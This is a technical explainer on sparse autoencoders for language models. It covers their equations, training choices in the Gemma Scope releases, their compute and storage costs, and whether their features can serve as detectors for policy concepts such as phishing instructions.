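# Sparse autoencoders for language models: what they cost to train and whether they find the safety concepts a policy needs

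## What a sparse autoencoder recovers, and what a policy monitor needs from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers don't specify what the entries should mean, but after training, some of them match things that people recognise, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or legal language. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and builds on decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing.

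A sparse autoencoder's list of features appeals to anyone who has to enforce a usage policy. If one entry matched "asking someone for a password", a developer could watch that entry while the model runs and step in when it becomes active. This plan depends on how much the autoencoder costs to train and whether its list contains that entry.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation has 512 numbers in some of the small models discussed below and thousands in current models.

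In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers pass information through a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far. The blocks come in two types: attention blocks, which mostly move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information held at one token.

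Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. They can then measure how strongly the concept is present by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results. Barez and colleagues call the assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Many experiments support it for particular concepts, but researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

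A vector of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of human text presumably needs more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra concepts along directions that overlap a little, which causes little confusion because most concepts are absent from most tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which a single number h stores two properties, A and B, each present with probability p. If h = A − B, then 1 means A, −1 means B and 0 means neither. The only confusion arises when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If p is one in a hundred, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each property. A purely linear decoder recovers at most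 50%, however rare the properties are.

Overlap of this kind would explain why single neurons make poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such mixed responses can also arise without superposition, so they don't prove it, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

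### The equations, and one example by hand

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of values f, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x, written x̂. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The matrix Wₑ has one row of weights per entry, b and bₑ are constants learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each d is a direction in activation space, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. An entry, with its direction and value, is a feature (many papers call it a latent). The number of features, n, is the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues trained widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

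Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, averaged over a large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Neither term uses labels. Researchers care about L0, the average number of features active on one token, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the standard loss penalises the sum of the feature values instead. Each feature's direction must also keep a length of one. Otherwise the network could shrink every value, lengthen every direction to compensate, and reduce the penalty without using fewer features. Newer designs enforce sparsity by other means, but the two aims are the same.

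Suppose a model has activations of only two numbers, and a dictionary for it has four directions. To keep the arithmetic short, set b to zero and let the encoder reuse the decoder's directions, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, do. The model is drafting an email, which it represents along d₂ with strength 2.5. It is also, more faintly, telling the recipient to click on something, along d₁ with strength 0.5. The activation is then

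x = 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (2, 2)

The encoder computes one score per direction, adds the bias and applies ReLU. The biases here are invented; training would find its own.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | Bias | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ (telling someone to click) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| d₂ (drafting an email) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| d₃ | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
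| d₄ | (0, −1) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The sparse code is a single number, 2.6 on d₂. The reconstruction is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves an error of (0.44, −0.08). The error's squared length is 0.20, or 2.5% of the activation's squared length of 8. The corresponding statistic for a whole dataset is explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. The result is good by this kind of measure, even though the code no longer contains the click instruction.

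An exact code exists, with 0.5 on d₁ and 2.5 on d₂, but at λ = 1 training favors the one-feature code because its total loss is lower. The exact code has no error and a penalty of 3.0, while the one-feature code has an error of 0.20 and a penalty of 2.6, for a total of 2.8. At λ = 0.1, the exact code has the lower loss, 0.30 compared with 0.46. The penalty makes the features readable, but it can also drop a faint second concept.

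The large bias on d₁ prevents false alarms. Because d₁ and d₂ overlap, an email that asks nobody to click anything would still score 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 on d₁. The bias sets a threshold above that score, but this also makes the feature miss a weak but real instruction.

### What the first dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer, about the simplest language model that has the problem. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from its MLP block (not from the residual stream) and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 did not fire on any of 100 million examples; such features are usually called dead. Another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. The team excluded both groups from further analysis.

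One author then scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The rubric included how specific and consistent an explanation was, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, though tests in which a language model wrote the explanations also found features more interpretable.

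The individual case studies are more useful for thinking about monitors. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. That precision is impressive because nobody trained the feature to detect Arabic, but it still misses some Arabic text. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those tokens. Bricken and colleagues chose this feature because Arabic letters have their own block of character codes, which makes it easy to check. A concept like "directing someone to click" has no such codes to check against.

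Cunningham and colleagues worked independently on the residual stream of two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They found a similar gap with punctuation. One feature fires only on apostrophes but misses some, and at least two others cover apostrophes in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't".

Cunningham and colleagues judged features in bulk using automatic labelling, in which a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it. The model then predicts from the description alone where the feature will activate in other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored better on average than individual neurons, random directions and components from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, SAE features scored about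 the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer hardly any advantage remained. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the labelling method may be partly responsible, since features in later layers can be harder to describe from the input text.

The first five features in one dictionary, taken in order, scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One was labeled "legal terms and court case references", which sounds like what a compliance team would want, but its score of 0.19 means the label predicts poorly.

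By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters, and dictionaries contained millions of features. They credit this work to Adly Templeton and colleagues, among others. But size alone does not show how much of a model the features cover. Bricken and colleagues had already tried to measure this in their tiny model by replacing the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The 4,096-feature dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The researchers warned against reading too much into these figures because the remainder may hide a long tail of rare features. They could not say what fraction of the model's "true features" they had found, assuming such a set exists.

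### A direction, a feature and a concept

People discussing SAEs easily confuse three things: a direction that the model uses, a feature that the SAE has learned and a concept that people have named. A monitor works only where the feature matches both the direction and the concept.

A model uses a direction if changing the activation along it changes the output in the expected way. Bricken and colleagues tested this for the Arabic feature and found that setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Training does not require the model to use the directions the SAE finds, because the loss rewards reconstructing activations and does not measure what later layers do with them. In a control experiment, the same team shuffled the language model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The dictionary still contained many clear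 features for single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore reveal little about the model.

For policy purposes, a concept is a property that people name in advance. The model may represent it along one direction, along several, or in a shape that isn't a direction at all. The dictionary may then give it one feature, split it among many, or leave it out. A common fault is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific feature has taken over its role. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not fire on "short" because "short" has its own feature.

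Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. A claim near the bottom is that some decoder can read a property from the activation. Higher claims are that a method has recovered the actual direction, that a reconstruction can stand in for the original activation, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour. The top level requires an account that predicts cases it was not fitted to. A monitor can be useful even if only the lower-level claims hold. It must read the concept reliably in the traffic it will face, but it does not need to explain how the model came to write a phishing email. This makes monitoring easier than the scientific problem, though it is harder in other respects.

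### What a monitor has to deliver

A policy monitor is a detector that reads activations while the model runs and triggers an action, such as a refusal or an alert, when a forbidden behaviour appears. A concrete policy helps here. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, propose to enforce policies with logical rules over small detectable elements of behaviour, much as network security tools match traffic against shared rule sets. Their rule against phishing, which means messages that trick people into handing over information or opening malicious links, reads as follows:

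`refuse if task:creating_content AND (directive:click OR directive:grant OR directive:personal_information)`

The rule is to refuse if the model is creating content and also directing someone to click, grant access or give personal information.

Rozenfeld and colleagues state even this short rule in two ways that don't match, once in words and once as a formula over a numbered list of elements. The formula replaces "grant" with "provide or give", and it treats personal information as a topic of conversation where the wording has an instruction. A detector for the topic would fire while the model drafts a privacy notice, which a detector for the instruction should not do. Taken literally, the rule would also block a shop's newsletter with a "click here" button. Better detection can't fix that, because the fault lies in the policy. A detector can only be expected to find the four ingredients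 as the policy's author meant them.

The policy's concepts come first, and the detector has to match them. If a dictionary has a feature for "text containing web links" instead of "directing someone to click", that feature represents a different concept from the one in the policy, however cleanly it fires.

The operator also has to know each detector's recall, the share of true cases it catches, because misses add up when a rule combines detectors. If the detectors for "creating content" and "directing someone to click" each catch 90% of true cases, and their misses are independent, a rule that requires both catches only 81% of phishing emails that rely on a click. The operator can't do this calculation for a feature with unknown gaps, such as the Arabic feature before it was checked against the character codes.

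False alarms are the harsher constraint. Rozenfeld and colleagues make low false positive rates a condition for any viable safeguard of this type, and complain that detectors trained on broad collections of hate speech also flag harmless talk about ethnic cultures. The problem is worse when the behavior being monitored is rare. If one conversation in a thousand involves phishing, a monitor that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch 950 real cases in a million conversations and raise 9,990 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten are wrong. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half the alarms are wrong. These rates are per conversation, and a detector that runs on every token needs a far lower rate per token. If it wrongly flags one token in 10,000, independently, and a single flag raises an alarm, it will raise false alarms in about 18% of harmless 2,000-token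 conversations.

The obvious alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe. Collect activations from texts that show the concept and from texts that don't, label them, and train a classifier that computes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold:

flag if w · x + c > t

Here w is a vector of learned weights, c is a constant and t is a threshold that the operator sets. A cruder version skips the training and uses the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones as its direction.

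Like a linear probe, a standard SAE feature computes one weighted sum of the activation, and it fires when that sum crosses a threshold. The two differ in how their weights are learned. The probe's weights are trained on labelled examples of the concept, while the feature's weights are trained alongside thousands of others to reconstruct activations using few active features at a time. The SAE's loss function does not reward a feature for matching the policy's concept, so any match is incidental.

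The probe's disadvantage is that someone must label examples for each new concept. This matters less than it first appears to, because measuring an SAE feature's recall also requires labelled examples. A failed probe also does not show that the concept is missing from the model. In the example from Shi and colleagues, where one number stores two properties, a linear probe reaches only half the possible score, although a nonlinear decoder recovers both properties almost perfectly.

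### The claim, and what stands behind it

In their review of earlier work, Rozenfeld and colleagues grant that SAEs can recover fine-grained features without supervision, but they object that training an SAE is "computationally expensive" and that SAEs "do not guarantee the discovery" of the particular safety concepts a policy needs. Together, these objections would rule out SAEs for most people with a policy to enforce.

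Rozenfeld and colleagues cite only two works for both parts of the claim, the 2023 papers by Bricken and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues. This is a narrow base, since one paper studied a single-layer model and the other worked mainly on models of at most 410 million parameters. The central experiments in both test whether the features that emerge are interpretable, not whether a given list of safety concepts is among them. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test the claim themselves. None of the methods they compare with GAVEL is an SAE, and their conclusion lists SAEs among the detection methods that future work should explore.

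The claim may still be right. Its second part fits the report by Bricken and colleagues, who could not say what share of features they had found. It also fits the advice of Barez and colleagues, who regard SAEs as a tool for discovering which features exist, and linear probes as more direct when the concept is already known. But the claim's wording makes it hard to use. "Expensive" needs a comparison, and the answer will be very different if the comparison is with a probe rather than with the language model itself. No learned detector comes with a guarantee, including GAVEL's, so "do not guarantee" does not set SAEs apart. Someone choosing a method needs to know what a dictionary costs to train for a model of a given size, how often it contains a usable feature for a concept like "directing someone to click", and how to check for that feature before relying on it.

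## Training a dictionary step by step

To train an SAE, researchers run text through a language model, save the activations from one place inside it, and fit an encoder and a decoder to them. Researchers make many of the choices that matter for a policy monitor before the fitting starts. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google trained SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3, a family of open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and described the method in enough detail for others to copy it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had developed most of that method in *Gemma Scope*, using the previous generation, Gemma 2.

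### Choose the layer and the site

In each layer, McDougall and colleagues read activations from the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. The residual stream suits a monitor best because it carries everything the earlier blocks have written about a token, while the other two sites each hold only one block's contribution.

Reconstruction errors can do more harm in the residual stream, though, probably because every later layer reads from it. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened most there. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing attention outputs did the most harm in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. A monitor that only reads activations doesn't change the model's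 predictions, so the residual stream remains a sensible default.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, placed their SAEs five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2. They reasoned that a layer near the end should hold many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. McDougall and colleagues offer their widest choice of SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The concept "directing someone to click" depends on the meaning of a phrase, which favours the middle or later layers. A developer who already has labelled examples can train a linear probe at each candidate depth and put the SAE where the probe works best.

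### Choose the text

Lieberum and colleagues used text similar to Gemma's pretraining data, which is plentiful and covers almost every subject. A deployed model, however, mostly handles chat and has had further training to follow instructions.

Dictionaries trained on pretraining text work surprisingly well on chat models. Lieberum and colleagues took SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and used them to reconstruct the chat version's activations while it answered 1,024 prompts. This worsened the model's predictions only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat version. The base SAEs compared less favorably on explained variance. The researchers guess that chat training mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones that barely affect the next token.

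Those new features could be the ones that matter for a monitor. The comparison also provides little evidence about them, because its "chat" SAEs were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat markers instead of real conversations.

McDougall et al. start each chat SAE from its pretraining counterpart and fine-tune it on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and responses from the Gemma model the SAE is for. He et al. also trained SAEs on chat models, but used educational web pages as the text. McDougall et al.'s method seems better for policy work, since the policy applies to what the model writes in conversation. Ordinary chats contain little phishing, so a developer may still need text chosen for the policy.

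The languages in the training text also matter. Of the test sets Lieberum and colleagues tried, their SAEs did worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament. The researchers attribute this to training text that was mostly English.

### Collect, shuffle and normalise the activations

The pipeline saves one activation per token, but it should skip padding and the markers for the start and end of a text. In chat data, Lieberum and colleagues also skipped the fixed tokens that introduce the user's turn. The activations of these tokens are much larger than the rest and identical in every document.

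Tokens from one document resemble each other, so the pipeline shuffles activations before training. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them in groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would add little, but did not check. They trained dictionaries of 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens, dictionaries of a million features on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Storing activations for this many tokens is expensive.

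Passage length matters if the monitor will read long conversations. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens. In the Gemma 2 SAEs, reconstruction error starts near zero and rises over the first few tokens, so the average error on very short passages is misleadingly low.

Activations also differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers. This changes the size of the reconstruction error, so the same sparsity weight λ would be far too strong in one layer and far too weak in another. Both Gemma teams therefore divide every activation by a constant so that the average squared length is one. If the average squared length is 400, the constant is 20. After training, they fold the constant into the SAE's weights so that the monitor can run on raw activations. Gao and colleagues instead scale each activation separately to length one, so a monitor built on their SAEs has to repeat that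 step for every token.

### Choose the width and the target L0

Google's Gemma Scope 2 comes in widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million, with L0 targets from 10 to 150. Its model card recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

A wider dictionary reconstructs better at the same L0, and it contains some features that narrower ones miss. But it may also use its extra capacity for splitting, in which one general feature becomes several specialised ones. A feature for phishing might turn into one for fake bank emails and another for fake parcel notices, and the operator would have to find both. Barez and colleagues add that a small dictionary takes less compute to run in a live monitor.

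The best L0 depends on the job. Gao and colleagues looked for the single feature that did best on each of 61 labelled classification tasks. In GPT-2, results improved as they let more features be active, then got worse. But simple descriptions of features as text patterns worked better with fewer active features. For someone looking for a named concept, training at two or three L0 values and comparing them on labelled examples is therefore safer than picking the lowest L0 because its features are easy to read.

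### Choose the activation rule

Every design computes a score for each feature, z = Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ, and then applies a rule to select which scores to keep. The original rule, f = ReLU(z), keeps every positive score and relies on the sparsity penalty described earlier (the L1 penalty).

This penalty depends on how strongly a feature is active as well as whether it is active, so training shrinks every value. If only one feature is active and its direction has a dot product s with the activation, the loss is lowest when the feature's value is s − λ/2. In the earlier phishing example, the email feature has s = 2.8. A value of 2.8 reconstructs the activation best, but at λ = 1 the loss is lowest at 2.3. At the same λ, a feature with s below 0.5 would get a value of zero.

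*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a related fault. A ReLU feature can suppress false positives only by lowering its bias, which reduces its activation on true positives by the same amount.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(Wₑ(x − b)), loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

This removes the shrinkage, and researchers can set L0 directly instead of searching for the right λ. Unfortunately, a comma gets as many features as a loaded phrase. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a budget shared across a batch of B tokens:

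fᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ if zᵢⱼ is among the kB largest scores in the batch, otherwise 0

Here i is the token and j the feature, and the loss is again the reconstruction error. If the rule were applied literally at run time, whether a feature fires could depend on other users' messages. Implementations such as the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoid this by estimating a single threshold θ from the training statistics and keeping any score above it at run time.

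JumpReLU, the rule in both Gemma releases, gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of active features, written ‖f‖₀:

fⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > θⱼ, otherwise 0, loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change to one usually has no effect on the output, since no score lies exactly at the threshold, and so the gradient is zero. Over many activations, though, raising a threshold switches the feature off in a few cases. Each time, this worsens the reconstruction a little and lowers the sparsity penalty by λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this trade-off from the scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold, and the optimiser uses the estimate in place of the zero gradient.

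Suppose two tokens have the scores below on four features, and feature 2 stands for "directing someone to click". The JumpReLU thresholds are 1.0, 0.7, 1.5 and 0.5.

| Rule | Token A: 3.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | Token B: 2.8, 2.5, 2.1, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | keeps all four | keeps all four |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 0.9 | 2.8, 2.5 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 2.8, 2.5, 2.1 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0, 0.9 | 2.8, 2.5, 2.1 |

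BatchTopK loses the faint click instruction in token A because stronger scores elsewhere fill the available slots. TopK keeps it here, but would drop it if another feature in token A scored above 0.9. Under JumpReLU, feature 2 fires whenever its score passes its own threshold, as a monitor should. The operator can also compute that score without running the rest of the encoder.

This is a better reason to choose JumpReLU than the quality of its features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 features without knowing which design each came from, and the designs scored about the same. They call JumpReLU a mild improvement overall.

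Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, can be combined with any of these rules. Researchers pick a series of sizes, and the first m features must reconstruct the activation alone at each size m:

x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the sizes are either fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. The method is meant to reduce absorption. If the first thousand features have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, a general feature among them must also cover the cases that a more specialised later feature would otherwise absorb. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that early features become general and later ones specialise. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. This training reduces absorption but, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation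 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it doesn't guarantee that another training run will find the same valuable features.

### Run the training

These are the main settings for the single-layer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999 |
| Batch size | 4,096 activations |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵, after a rise over the first 1,000 steps |
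| Sparsity weight | rises from 0 to λ over the first 50,000 steps |
| Starting thresholds | 0.001 for every feature |
| Window around each threshold | 0.001 |
| Starting encoder | the decoder's directions |
| Decoder directions | reset to length one after every update |

With the standard JumpReLU loss, researchers have to try several values of λ to reach the L0 they want. McDougall and colleagues replace the penalty with a quadratic one around a target L*:

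loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(2/L*)(‖f‖₀ − L*)²

The loss rises when too many or too few features are active. McDougall and colleagues say the factor 2/L* is meant to make the pull towards sparsity roughly equal to that of the standard penalty when the number of active features is twice the target. Differentiating the printed formula gives a pull four times as strong, so λ from an older JumpReLU run needs retuning.

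The Gemma schedule's 50,000-step sparsity warm-up gives features time to become useful before the penalty reaches full strength. It requires a long run, since the warm-up alone uses about 205 million activations. The small JumpReLU run in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) lasted only 30,000 steps, or 123 million tokens, so it would have ended before a warm-up of that length finished. Its own warm-up took 1,500 steps. He et al. used 2,000 warm-up steps, with batches of 20,480.

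### Check for signs of failure

Researchers track a few general metrics during and after training. Bad values are a reason to stop and fix the run, but a dictionary with good values may still lack the concept a policy needs.

Dead features waste some of the dictionary's width. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without precautions, while only 7% died with precautions in a dictionary of 16 million. Barez and colleagues give 10–50% for poorly tuned SAEs. One precaution is the starting encoder in the table above. Another is an auxiliary loss, which trains dead features to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. Older designs reset dead features instead. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each dead feature gets a new direction based on the activation with the largest error in the current batch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead features under JumpReLU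 without resetting.

Dead features become more common when L0 is very low. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on synthetic data, they increased at an L0 of 15 even with an auxiliary loss, especially under Matryoshka training. Many of them still fired occasionally, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

Developers of a safety monitor should be careful about which features they call dead. Barez and colleagues mention a cut-off of one token in 10,000, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues use one in 10 million. A real feature for phishing could easily fire on fewer than one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, and resetting features below that cut-off would erase it.

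At the other extreme, some features fire on more than 10% of tokens. They tend to be hard to interpret and are useless as alarms. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that such features made up less than 0.06% of a 131,000-feature dictionary, or at most 78 features. But 78 features that each fire on 10% of tokens would add almost eight to the average L0. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent features, and its aggressive form eliminated every feature above 10%.

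Researchers can find duplicate features by comparing decoder directions. Each direction has length one, so a dot product close to one means that two features are nearly the same. Duplicates also tend to fire together. Barez and colleagues trace them to weak sparsity pressure, unbalanced data or a poor solution, so the natural fixes are to lower L0, improve the mix of text or retrain from a new random seed. Retraining is risky because often fewer than half of the features reappear with a new seed, so an operator who has found a good feature should keep that exact dictionary.

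Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation, x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this error to their GPT-4 SAEs. It implies that a dictionary of 131,072 features with 32 active explains about 58% of the variation. Raising the number active to 128 increases this to about 66%, while widening the dictionary to 16.8 million features with 32 active increases it to 70%. The formula also implies that with 32 active features, about 20% stays unexplained however wide the dictionary is. Explained variation differs between layers and models, so a sudden drop compared with neighbouring layers is a better sign of a problem than a value below a fixed threshold. He and colleagues saw such a drop at the attention output of layer 2, only in their 65,000-feature SAEs,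 and suspect that the larger dictionary had split the activations into too many pieces.

The last check is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Many papers compare this with the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros, and report the share of that damage the reconstruction avoids. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained scores 98.2%, but zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

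More width or a higher L0 usually reduces this loss. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few SAEs with an extra penalty for changing the model's predictions. The penalty favours features that the model uses, but it does little to help an SAE capture a concept that hardly affects the next token, even if a policy forbids that concept.

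## What a dictionary costs and how to lower the cost

A little arithmetic is enough to test the complaint that SAEs need a lot of compute. The compute goes to collecting activations and fitting the SAE, and the total depends mainly on four numbers: the size of each activation (d), the number of training tokens (T), the number of parameters in the language model (N), and the width of the dictionary (M).

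### The bill for one dictionary

Each feature has d weights in the encoder and d in the decoder, so an SAE with M features has about 2dM parameters, plus a few biases and thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token. Two, a multiplication and an addition, compute the output, and the other four compute how to adjust the weights.

The language model must process the same text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2NT for N parameters and T tokens. It takes fewer if the model stops at the layer whose activations the SAE is trained on. Each number in a stored activation takes two bytes at 16-bit precision.

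A good test case is the training run in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 million tokens to train SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each activation vector in this model has 2,304 numbers, and N is about 2 billion.

| Item | Formula | This run |
|---|---|---|
| SAE parameters | 2dM | 0.34 billion |
| Fitting the SAE | 6 × 2dM × T | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations |
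| Collecting activations, whole model | 2NT | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Collecting activations, stopping at layer 12 of 26 | about NT | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Storing activations | d × T × 2 bytes | 2.3 TB |

The two jobs together take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Korznikov and colleagues used a single Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that can do at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The work would take under two hours at that speed, but they report about 12 hours per SAE. The gap isn't surprising, since a GPU also spends time moving weights and activations in and out of memory. They give the same rounded figure for their SAEs on Llama 3 8B, where the formulas give 6.4 hours at full speed. A realistic estimate of training time is therefore two to seven times the ideal time from the formulas.

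Assuming a GPU-hour costs $2 and storing a terabyte costs $20 a month, the Gemma SAE costs about $24 to train, and its activations cost $46 a month to store. For a single dictionary, it is cheaper to generate activations during training, hold enough in memory to shuffle, and discard them after use.

A linear probe takes 1/500 of the compute that the SAE does. With 10,000 labelled examples of 200 tokens each, the model has to process 2 million tokens. Running it only up to the same layer takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and fitting the probe adds almost nothing.

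Training an SAE doesn't save compute over training probes, even when a policy names many concepts and one dictionary serves them all. The labelled examples used to measure a feature's recall can also train a probe with almost no extra compute. A dictionary is therefore worth training only if it saves people's time or finds something that a probe would miss.

### When collecting activations costs more than training

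Collecting activations takes more compute than training the SAE whenever the part of the model that runs has more than three times as many parameters as the SAE. In the Gemma example, the two steps take about the same amount. If the dictionary had only 16,384 features, collecting activations would take more than four times as much compute as training.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, report an extreme case. They studied models that take both images and text, and trained a 16,384-feature SAE to look for signs of implicit toxicity, where an image and a caption are harmful only in combination. Training took about 28 minutes on one Nvidia A6000. Extracting the activations for 322,000 examples took about 15 hours on four of them, or nearly 130 times as many GPU-hours.

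The ratio is so lopsided because Park and colleagues averaged the activations within each example. The model had to process every token and image, but the SAE received only one vector per example. A monitor that checks each token needs an SAE trained on individual tokens, so training takes up a larger share of the total compute. Still, this case shows that SAE training time alone can understate the compute needed to produce a dictionary.

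### From one dictionary to hundreds

The cost of training several dictionaries is roughly the cost of one SAE multiplied by the number of layers, sites, widths, sparsity levels and random seeds. Korznikov and colleagues tried five values of L0 for each of three designs, which comes to 15 SAEs and 180 GPU-hours for one layer, not counting their baselines. Training one such SAE at each of three sites in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would produce 78 dictionaries and take 936 GPU-hours. Repeating this for every combination of two widths, two values of L0 and three seeds would take more than 11,000 GPU-hours, or about $22,000 at the assumed price.

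Lieberum and colleagues trained an even larger suite, Gemma Scope, with more than 400 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and more than 30 million features in total. This took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to generate the larger model's outputs that Gemma learned to imitate. The average per SAE was less than 0.04% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

The 15% figure can be converted into dollars only roughly. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the model would have taken about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²² for the SAEs. On A100s running at 40% of their top speed, the SAEs would take about 144,000 GPU-hours and cost almost $290,000.

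Storage may have been the bigger burden. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes. At the assumed price, that would cost $450,000 a month, though Google presumably pays less to use its own machines. They used 8 billion tokens for most dictionaries. At that number, the activations from one site in Gemma 2 2B fill 37 terabytes, and those from three sites in each of its 26 layers fill about 2.9 petabytes. The 9B model needs more space because it has more layers and longer activations.

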